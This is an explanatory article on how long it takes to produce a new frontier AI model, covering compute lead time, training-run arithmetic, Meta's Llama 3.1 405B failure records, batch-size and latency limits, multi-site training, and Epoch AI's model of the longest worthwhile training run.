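# Windup time in frontier AI: how training runs, experiments and computer building limit the pace of new models

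## What must happen before a new frontier model exists

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world when it is built. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that build them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and computers find useful values for them only by processing trillions of words and other pieces of data. This takes months and tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and it follows a long series of trials that outsiders rarely see.

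The windup time of a model is the time from the decision to build a new generation until the trained model exists. Researchers more often speak of training time, lead time or retraining, each of which covers only part of this period. Windup time matters for AI forecasts because an existing model can spread quickly to new users, while a more capable one requires developers to build computers, run experiments and complete training first. How much this delay slows the growth of AI capabilities is an open question.

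### From chips to a tested model

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many calculations at once. The chips sit in data centers that use a lot of electricity, and a developer either builds its own or rents capacity. Lead time is the delay between committing money to new computers and being able to use them. The Hindustan Times, in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), described companies that depend on data-center projects lasting years, and a startup, Arcee, whose deal for money and computing capacity collapsed when its partner's data center ran late. A laboratory's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, for experiments, training and serving customers. If that stock is already large enough for the next model, work can start immediately and lead time is not part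 of the windup.

A training run is a continuous process in which a computer uses data to adjust a model's parameters, and the final run produces the model for release. Because a large run is too expensive to repeat, developers use experiments on small models to make its main choices beforehand. "Compute" usually means an amount of calculation, and experiment compute is the part used to test ideas and settings.

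Most frontier developers publish little about this work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception among large models, although the six open models it describes compete mainly with other open models. The team had planned for its largest model to process about 67 million tokens (words or pieces of words) before each adjustment of the parameters. On three small models, it compared a scaled-down version of that amount with one about half as large, trying nine settings of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for each combination of model and amount. The smaller amount reduced the models' error on the training data by 3 to 5 percent. On separate test data the gain was about 1 percent at most, and one of the three models did slightly worse. The team halved the planned amount for the real run. Developers often have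 only evidence of this strength, since a test at full size would cost as much as the run itself.

Commercial laboratories can spend far more on trials than on the final run those trials prepare for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3 and 22.6 percent over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. Experiments' share of the spending is probably higher than their share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

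Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a very large body of text and other data, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a training run can now take three months or more. Each adjustment starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so a developer cannot run all the steps at once.

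Training runs also sometimes have to repeat steps, and each repeated step takes up time on the full set of chips. The largest K2-Horizon model needed 450,000 steps to process 15.1 trillion tokens. When its error suddenly jumped, training usually resumed from the latest saved copy. In 40 cases the K2 Team went back further, once by more than 4,000 steps. At one point, training resumed from the same copy more than 40 times and got past the problem only after returning to an earlier copy.

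Post-training shapes a pretrained model for the work people want from it. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions in parallel, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one in a few minutes. The team then trained the merged model on demonstrations. The whole stage took 13.3 days of running time, with 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for the demonstrations. The calendar time was longer because there were gaps in which the team prepared data, ran trials or waited for chips.

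Developers test a model throughout its development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets its specifications. The stages of development often overlap. Checks on the finished model before release don't strictly count as windup time, because the trained model already exists. These checks delay customers more than the laboratory, since its own researchers may already be using the model.

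### The arithmetic of a training run

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The compute of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, calculates this total from the chips a developer used and the time it used them. The same relation, turned round, gives the length of the run:

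run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip could perform under ideal conditions, and utilization is the share of that speed that the run achieves. The product in the brackets is the number of operations the whole computer actually performs each second, so dividing the total work by it gives the length of the run in seconds.

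According to Epoch AI, utilization in large runs is typically 30 to 50 percent because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At the same utilization, 256 chips finish in one day what 128 chips finish in two, but utilization is harder to maintain as the number of chips grows and they have more data to exchange. Reinforcement learning uses the hardware less efficiently than pretraining because much of the time goes into generating the model's attempts, and Denain and Wu assumed a much lower utilization for it. The same number of FLOP therefore takes longer in reinforcement learning than in pretraining on the same chips.

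Developers choose how much computation a training run uses. Epoch AI found that, for the largest training runs from 2018 on, the number of chips grew by about 1.7 times a year and the speed of each chip by about 1.4 times. These changes would have made training much shorter if the amount of computation had stayed the same. Developers used them for bigger runs instead, and also let the length of the runs grow by about 1.5 times a year.

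Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a certain result, the same chips supply twice the effective compute, and a laboratory can either reach that result in half the time or train for as long as before and get a more capable model.

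### Windup time and cadence

Cadence is the interval between one new model and the next. It equals the windup time only if a laboratory finishes each model before it starts another. If every model takes 18 months from decision to finished training, and the laboratory starts a new project every 6 months, it will finish a model every 6 months once the first is done.

| Project | Work starts | Trained model exists |
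|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | month 18 |
| B | month 6 | month 24 |
| C | month 12 | month 30 |
| D | month 18 | month 36 |

From month 18 on, a new model appears every six months, with three projects under way at any time. If the windup time rises to 24 months from project B onward, model B arrives in month 30, a year after model A. After that, new models again appear every six months, with four projects under way. The longer windup therefore causes a single six-month delay.

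So the fact that training takes several months does not show that new models must be several months apart, and still less that progress is slow. The size of the improvement from one model to the next matters as much as the interval. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates the two for the case in which AI systems help to build their successors. His "generation time", the nearest existing term to windup time, is the time it takes to go once around that loop. The doubling time of capability also depends on what each trip around the loop achieves:

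doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(capability after the loop ÷ capability before it)

A 12-month loop that quadruples some measure of capability has the same doubling time, 6 months, as a 6-month loop that doubles it.

The windup still causes delays when projects overlap. In the table, projects B and C begin before model A exists. They can use lessons from A in later stages, such as post-training, but D is the earliest project whose designers can use A from the start. An idea that depends on having A, and that must shape a new model from the beginning, therefore takes 18 months to reach a finished model, even though a new model arrives every 6 months. The projects also share one stock of compute, so a laboratory that runs more of them at once has fewer chips for each.

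This delay matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical in which AI that does AI research makes algorithmic progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each loop adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so a minimum windup rules out only the most extreme mathematical case. Ord's examples of loops range from decades for a new kind of chip-making machinery, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes in the software around a model. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the model changes. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the frictions that could slow such an explosion, but say there is no direct evidence of how much they would slow it.

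### Making models and deploying them

Deploying an existing model runs on a different timescale from making a new one. A trained model is a file of parameters, which its developer can copy onto any suitable chips. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many". Training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. When training ends, the chips used for it can run the model instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies at once, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses this estimate. If developers have the model use a hundred times as much computation on every task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

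Use of a model can multiply within days if chips are available, while its successor is still months away. A steep rise in users or revenue is evidence about deployment, but only weak evidence of how fast new models' capabilities are growing.

Running a trained model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, uses chips that could otherwise train the next model or test ideas for it. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Customer demand for the output of AI models has since risen, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that it is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A successful model can therefore delay its successor because serving customers takes up chips, although those customers also help pay for the next computers. Research projects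 compete with one another for chips as well. The Hindustan Times reported that Google cut the computing power of a team under Noam Shazeer, a researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, in favor of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterward.

### Four possible limits

The most obvious thing that could delay a new model is training time. Training steps run in sequence, so a useful run may have a minimum length, however many chips are available. Money could run short before that minimum matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A laboratory with enough money may still not know what to train, in which case it is limited by experiments and the compute and researchers they require. The last possible limit is hardware supply.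 The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, and a developer that wants to grow faster than that has to take a larger share of the supply from others or wait for more data centers.

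## Llama 3.1 405B: how long a training run takes and why more chips shorten it only so far

The time the final training run takes is one limit on the pace of new models. To work out how long a run took and what would have shortened it, outsiders need to know the number of chips, their speed, the amount of data and what went wrong. Few developers publish all of this, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, on a wide range of tests. Newer models are far more capable, but developers still train in steps, on chips that have to wait for one another, so Meta's figures still help explain why adding chips shortens a run only so far.

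### From parameters to days

A common rule gives the approximate compute of a pretraining run:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find how a change in each parameter would change the error, and this takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B processed 15.6 trillion tokens, so its total was

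6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta gives, which is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, a GPU made by Nvidia, out of a cluster of about 24,000. Each chip performed about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41 percent of its peak speed. At that speed, the run would take

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 400 trillion per second) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

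The actual run took longer than 67 days, partly because Meta trained on only 8,192 chips at one stage. At that size, the whole run would have taken about 125 days. Breakdowns and maintenance also interrupted training, but useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, so stoppages alone would stretch the 67 days to 74 at most. The estimate is consistent with Meta's log of interruptions, which covers 54 days of pretraining.

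Each added chip speeds up training less than the one before, and eventually adding more doesn't speed it up at all. If speed kept rising in proportion to the number of chips, 164,000 chips would finish this run in a week and 1.6 million in 16 hours.

### Failures and checkpoints

All the chips in a run work on the same step and wait for one another's results, so a single broken GPU can stop the entire job. Meta counted 466 interruptions in the 54 days, about one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade software or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected:

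| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| All other causes | 78 |

GPU problems of all kinds account for 268 of the 419, or 64 percent. (Meta puts the share at 58.7 percent, but its percentages do not match its counts.) Engineers had to do substantial work by hand only three times, because software handled the rest.

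Some faults slow a run without stopping it. A single slow chip can hold up thousands of others, and Meta built tools to find such chips. The chips also slowed down in the midday heat, so training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters and the other numbers needed to continue training, limit the damage from a failure. The job restarts from the latest checkpoint, so each failure loses on average half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time it takes to restart. With a failure every three hours, a developer that saves every 30 minutes loses an average of 15 minutes of work in every 180, or 8 percent. Saving every 10 minutes reduces the loss to about 3 percent. But the chips pause while they save, and thousands of them writing up to 4 gigabytes each can briefly overwhelm the storage system. Meta therefore worked to shorten each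 pause so that it could save more often. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

Larger runs fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average of 2.7 hours between failures for the Llama run, against 7.9 hours for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. If each chip failed as often as in the Llama run, a run on ten times as many chips would break down unexpectedly about every 18 minutes. Developers would then need to save and restart much faster. *Agora* (2026), which is about training over the internet, lists the usual remedies in large data centers: frequent checkpoints, spare machines, and software that detects a fault and restarts the job. At Meta's scale, these kept the time lost to failures below 10 percent of the run.

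Training can also go wrong when all the hardware works. Meta chose a "dense" design, in which every token uses all the parameters, partly because it is stable, and it saw few sudden jumps in the model's error. Many newer models are "sparse", with more parameters but only a small part of them used for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek had serious trouble with such jumps in its two sparse V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped the jumps only temporarily. DeepSeek found that it could prevent them by using slightly outdated parameters to choose which part of the model processes each token. This method slows training by about 20 percent, but the software switches it on only after a jump and off again later, so it added negligible time to the whole run.

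### How much data a step can use

A batch is the data that a model processes in one training step. The computer uses the batch to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Since the steps have to run in order, chips can share only the work within a single step.

A developer with more chips can use them to process larger batches, so the run needs fewer steps. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens to keep the early training stable. It doubled the batch size after 252 million tokens and doubled it again, to 16 million, after 2.87 trillion. On this schedule the run took about 1.15 million steps, and each 16-million-token step took about six seconds on 16,384 chips. With batches of 4 million tokens throughout, the run would have needed 3.9 million steps.

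Larger batches stop helping at some point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient for all the data, much as a poll estimates what a whole country thinks. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch removes enough noise that the computer can safely make an adjustment about twice as large, so the run needs half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch further barely improves it.

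McCandlish and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this change with a single number, the critical batch size. In their model, the progress made in one step is

progress = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

A batch of exactly the critical size achieves half the progress of an infinitely large one. It follows that the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. Other sizes trade steps against data:

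| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |

Doubling the batch from a quarter of the critical size to half of it cuts the number of steps by 40 percent and requires 20 percent more data. Doubling it from twice the critical size to four times cuts the steps by only 17 percent and requires 67 percent more data. Processing that extra data takes more computation, so most of the added chips do work that a smaller batch would have made unnecessary.

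McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 examples, for a small network trained on images, to more than 10 million for other tasks. They could predict the size to within about a factor of ten by measuring how much the gradients of different examples differ. The critical size tends to grow during a run because, as the model improves, its remaining errors are subtler and take more data to detect. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it more directly, with short stretches of extra training, and found that it starts near zero, rises and then levels off. Increasing the batch size during training to follow this curve cut the number of steps by 43 percent.

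For planning a run, the most useful recent finding is that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of data. *Power Lines* (2025) found that it grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and quotes an earlier fit for a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens, more than twice Meta's largest. The fit comes from a model over a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so it may be far off at this scale. Still, the K2 Team, which trained on nearly as much data, chose 34 million after its small experiments gave evidence against 67 million. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that the number of steps needed at each batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

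If the fit holds, a developer that trains on four times as much data can use batches only about twice as large, so the run needs about twice as many steps. Larger runs therefore take more steps, no matter how many chips the developer has.

A better optimizer, the rule for turning a gradient into an adjustment of the parameters, can raise the useful batch size. Meta used an optimizer called AdamW. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with a newer one, Muon, on sparse models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Only the results with Muon kept improving as the batches grew. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the parameters of V4-Pro, with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. At that size, training on the model's 33 trillion tokens takes about 350,000 steps, less than a third of Llama's number for twice as much data.

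### Splitting a step among more chips

More chips can also make each step shorter, if each does a smaller share of the same batch. Meta divided the work in three ways. It kept 128 copies of the model, and each copy processed its own share of the batch. Within each copy, it divided the layers (the successive stages of calculation that every token passes through) into 16 groups. It split the calculations inside each layer among the 8 chips of one server. This makes 128 × 16 × 8 = 16,384 pieces, one for each chip.

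The chips then have to exchange their results. Those that share a layer exchange them many times in every step, so Meta put them in the same server, where the connections are fastest. The 128 copies combine their gradients at the end of each step so they all make the same adjustment.

Dividing the work more finely makes this exchange a larger part of the job. Most of the calculation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Halving the length and width of a chip's tables cuts its multiplications to an eighth, but cuts the data it has to move only to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that an H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Tables much smaller than 900 by 900 therefore leave the chip sitting idle until data arrives. The connections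 between chips move data even more slowly than main memory does.

Meta's figures show the beginning of this effect. Each chip performed 430 trillion FLOP per second when 8,192 were used, and 400 trillion when 16,384 were used with the same total batch. Twice as many chips therefore made the computer 1.86 times as fast. The loss is small at this scale but grows as more chips are added. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that once data movement has become the main obstacle, eight times as many chips make a run only four to five times as fast.

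### The shortest possible step

A developer can buy more bandwidth (the data that connections carry each second), but latency (the delay before even the smallest result arrives) is harder to reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that multiplying two matrices on an A100, the Nvidia chip generation before the H100, took at least about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), however small the matrices were. They allowed about the same amount of time for the network, for a total of 9 microseconds.

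These delays add up because the layers run one after another. In the simplified model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so

shortest possible run = steps × layers × 4 × 9 microseconds

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so latency sets a minimum of about 4.5 milliseconds per training step. At that speed, its 1.15 million steps would take about an hour and a half, and adding chips could not shorten this. Meta's run took 67 days, more than a thousand times longer, so latency had no practical effect on it.

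The limit on how far more chips can shorten a run matters for much larger models, which need more steps and usually more layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months. They assumed H100 chips in servers of eight, with standard network connections between the servers, and about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. In their simplest calculation, the batch is 4 million tokens and the model has 100 layers. In the full version, batch size and layer count grow slowly with the size of the run, and a program searches for the fastest way to divide the work. They also assumed that no chip fails, which makes their results somewhat optimistic.

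For dense models, utilization begins to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 500 times the compute of the Llama run. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency makes a three-month run impossible at any utilization. At the growth rate of the time, 4.2 times a year, the largest runs were expected to reach the first level around 2027 and the second around 2031.

The largest feasible run grows with the square of the time allowed, so a developer that accepts six months instead of three can do four times as much computation before it reaches the same limit. The rule also implies that runs far below the limit could be much shorter. With enough chips, a run with Llama's compute could shrink to about four days before utilization fell sharply. Meta's run took months mainly because of the number of chips Meta used and the amount of computation it wanted.

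Better hardware and methods would raise the limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where utilization would start to fall for dense models under several hypothetical improvements:

| Change | Utilization starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| None (H100 chips and networks of 2024) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The fast connections inside a server extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
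| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Useful batch size grows much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Wider models with fewer layers would help too, but researchers know little about how much worse they would perform. The batch size makes the largest difference and is the least certain part of the calculation. One study by DeepSeek found the faster growth in the last row of the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought relying on this result was rather optimistic, partly because many of the models in that study were small for the amount of data they processed.

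Training batches have since grown, which raises the limits on the size of training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batches are 24 times the 4 million tokens in the simple calculation. Since the limits rise with the square of the batch size, this alone would raise them more than 500-fold. The real gain is smaller because V4-Pro is a sparse model and processes far more than 20 tokens per parameter, both of which lower the limits. Even so, 2027 and 2031 now look too early as estimates of when these obstacles will stop training runs from growing. Cost may stop the growth sooner, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 chip rental prices.

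### Training at several sites

Well before it meets these limits, a developer may have no single site with enough chips or electricity for the run it wants. It can then split the run among several data centers. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. The paper predicts that this will become more common as power becomes harder to obtain in one place.

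The usual way to train a model across sites is to keep a copy at each one, let each copy process part of the batch and combine the gradients after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at two sites, each site would have to receive about 405 billion numbers per step, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Doing this within a six-second step takes a connection of about 1.1 terabits per second. That is a lot for a long-distance line, but less than the 3.2 terabits per second of network capacity in each eight-chip server of the K2-Horizon cluster. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about five milliseconds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that large companies could get the capacity from unused fiber-optic cables across the United States.

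Combining the gradients remains the main difficulty. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes special hardware inside the network that would add up the updates as they travel, so that chips spend less time idle. Other groups exchange updates less often. *PowerScale* (2026) argues for letting each site work alone between exchanges of parameters, because this tolerates slow connections and changes in the power supply. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" instead divides the model itself among sites, which requires constant fast communication between them.

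Public demonstrations of training over long distances have used much smaller models. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, was trained across three continents. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that academic researchers trained on three public supercomputers, LUMI, Frontier and Snellius, because the share of time available on any one of them was too small. These projects combine chips at different sites into one run, but the training steps must still happen in order, so adding sites shortens a run only in the way that adding chips at one site would.

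### What developers no longer disclose

The calculation for Llama 3.1 can rarely be repeated for newer models. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 open models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Only two met the criterion for the final run's compute, and only two met the one for the duration of development. Some others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget, but not in enough detail to meet the compute criterion. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 5, 4 and then 3 over successive releases.

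The DeepSeek-V4 paper gives the number of tokens, the largest batch size and the 49 billion parameters that V4-Pro uses for each token. By the rule of six, training V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of Llama's total, because the rule counts only the parameters in use. This would take about 17 days on Meta's 16,384 chips at the speed Meta achieved. But DeepSeek's account of its infrastructure and pretraining does not give the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the duration, so the real run may have taken much longer.

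Outsiders fill such gaps with assumptions. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, estimates that one training step of the Chinese model Kimi K2 would take about 16 seconds on an idealized cluster of 2,048 H100s. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that developers have not disclosed the principles they follow when changing the batch size during large runs.

Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, generally no longer publish the number of parameters, tokens or chips, or the length of the training run. Figures for their training times therefore rest largely on estimates, including the figures behind the trend toward longer runs that Epoch AI found.

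Public projects are more open, but their runs are a poor guide to the frontier. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 days of effective training for a Spanish-led model with 2 billion parameters, 49 days for one with 7 billion, and an estimate of about 215 days for one with 40 billion. The largest is a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but its run was expected to last about three times as long. Once the developers' supercomputer opened to other users, they also had to wait for enough free machines before restarting after each failure.

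## Epoch AI's calculation of the longest worthwhile run

A developer that cannot get more chips can still do more computation by training for longer. But to finish by a given date, a longer run has to start earlier, with the chips and algorithms available then. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, that this limits how long a run can usefully be. If two developers aim to finish on the same date, the one that starts later has less time to train but can buy better chips and use better algorithms. Once the earlier run exceeds a certain length, the later one produces the better model.

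### The trade-off between time and better chips

Suppose that a developer has a fixed sum of money and must finish its model by time T. It buys all its chips at time S and trains on them without a break until T. Let H(S) be the number of FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of chips performs if the developer buys them at time S. Each dollar then yields

F = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises H(S) and shortens the time left, T − S. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that H grows exponentially at a constant rate g. At the best starting time, a slightly longer delay neither raises nor lowers F, so the derivative of F is zero:

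dF/dS = H(S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket must be. The best length of the run, L = T − S, is therefore

L = 1/g

The best length for a run does not depend on the deadline, the budget or the starting quality of the chips. In 2022, the computation that a dollar could buy was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.28 a year, or 2.3 percent a month. Starting a 43-month run one month later, with the same deadline, also shortens it by 2.3 percent, so the gain and the loss cancel out. A longer run would benefit from starting later, because one month is a smaller share of its training time, and a shorter run would benefit from starting earlier. The best length is therefore about 43 months, or 3.6 years.

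Algorithms improve during the wait as well. If the developer has to choose its methods at the start, a later start gives more effective compute from the same FLOP. Exponential growth rates add up when the quantities multiply, so

L = 1/(rate for chips + rate for algorithms)

Sevilla and colleagues took their rate of algorithmic progress from an earlier study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years. That rate, 0.54 a year, cuts the longest worthwhile run to 1.2 years.

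Budgets were growing even faster. The compute of large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, and better chips explained only a small part of this. The rest, a rate of about 1.03 a year, came from higher spending. A developer that waits for a larger budget as well as better chips should train for only 9.1 months, and one that also waits for better algorithms for 6.5 months. (The original report gave 2.5 months for this last case because of an error, which its authors corrected in 2023.)

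### Adding chips during a run

These results assume that the developer buys all its chips on the first day. In practice it can save a checkpoint, install more chips and continue. If I(t) is the total money available by time t, and I′(t) is the rate at which new money arrives, the run's computation becomes

F = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, from u = S to T

The first term is the computation done by the original chips, and the integral adds the computation done by every chip bought later. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiated this expression, the growth of the budget canceled out and the longest worthwhile run went back to 3.6 years. Next year's money will buy chips for the run whether it starts now or next year, so a rising budget is no longer a reason to wait.

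New algorithms are harder to add, since a change to a model's basic design usually means starting again. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips during the run but has to keep its original algorithms. Writing h, a and b for the growth rates of chips, algorithms and budgets, they found that the best length satisfies

(1 + a/(b + h)) × h × L + (a × b)/(b + h)² × (e^((b + h) × L) − 1) = 1

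This has to be solved numerically. With the 2022 rates, L is 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms with a fixed budget. Delaying the start improves the algorithms for the whole run, including the work of chips that arrive late, but the time lost is at the beginning, when the developer has the fewest chips.

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest worthwhile run |
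|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |

The last row is closest to a frontier developer's situation, provided the run can use the extra chips efficiently, which gets harder as their number grows.

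Sevilla and colleagues thought their figures were probably too high. Uncertainty about how fast chips and algorithms will improve is a reason to avoid tying up money in one long project. Hardware failures and software bugs also make long runs less attractive. A developer that rents its chips has even less reason to train for a long time, because it can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short run. Sevilla and colleagues did not study renting in depth, because this works only for runs that need a small part of the capacity on the market, and they were interested in the largest runs.

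### The 2025 update and the trend in run lengths

Emberson and Edelman (2025), in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, repeated the calculation with newer data. They estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result 3-fold each year, and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The natural logarithm turns these yearly factors into growth rates:

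L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years ≈ 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The update leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can add new chips during a run. The case that Sevilla and colleagues added a year later suggests that this omission makes its estimate somewhat too long. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. Dividing by 1.35 for better chips and by 1.4 for longer runs leaves spending growth of about 2.6-fold a year. With this figure and the 2025 rates, the formula for a developer that adds chips during the run gives 6.7 months instead of 8.6.

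The exact optimum matters less than it may seem, because runs of quite different lengths do almost as well. In the simple model with a fixed budget, a run of length L gets the following share of the best possible effective compute:

share = (L ÷ best length) × e^(1 − L ÷ best length)

If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run gets 67 percent of the maximum for the same money, and six-month and one-year runs each get 94 percent. A three-year run gets only 17 percent. The model therefore gives a strong reason to avoid runs of several years, but hardly any reason to prefer nine months to six.

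Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. On this trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The trend also implies that a typical frontier run would take a little over three months in mid-2024 and about seven and a half months in December 2026.

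Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Epoch AI suggests they could do this by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters.

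The formula also shows how the length of a run should respond to faster research. If the rate of algorithmic progress doubled, the yearly improvement would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold (3 × 3), and

L = 1/(2 × ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.40 years ≈ 4.8 months

A forecast that assumes a fixed training time could therefore overstate the delay during a period of fast progress, such as an intelligence explosion, because developers would have good reason to choose shorter runs. Each run would use somewhat less computation but start with much better algorithms.

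### Whether developers choose run lengths this way

In 2023, a researcher with a mentor at Epoch AI compared the original model with records of 746 past training runs, 95 of which had enough information for most of the comparisons. The longest, from 2019, took six months. That is shorter than any figure in the corrected table, but it's weak support for the theory, because many other explanations for the length of runs would also allow a maximum of six months.

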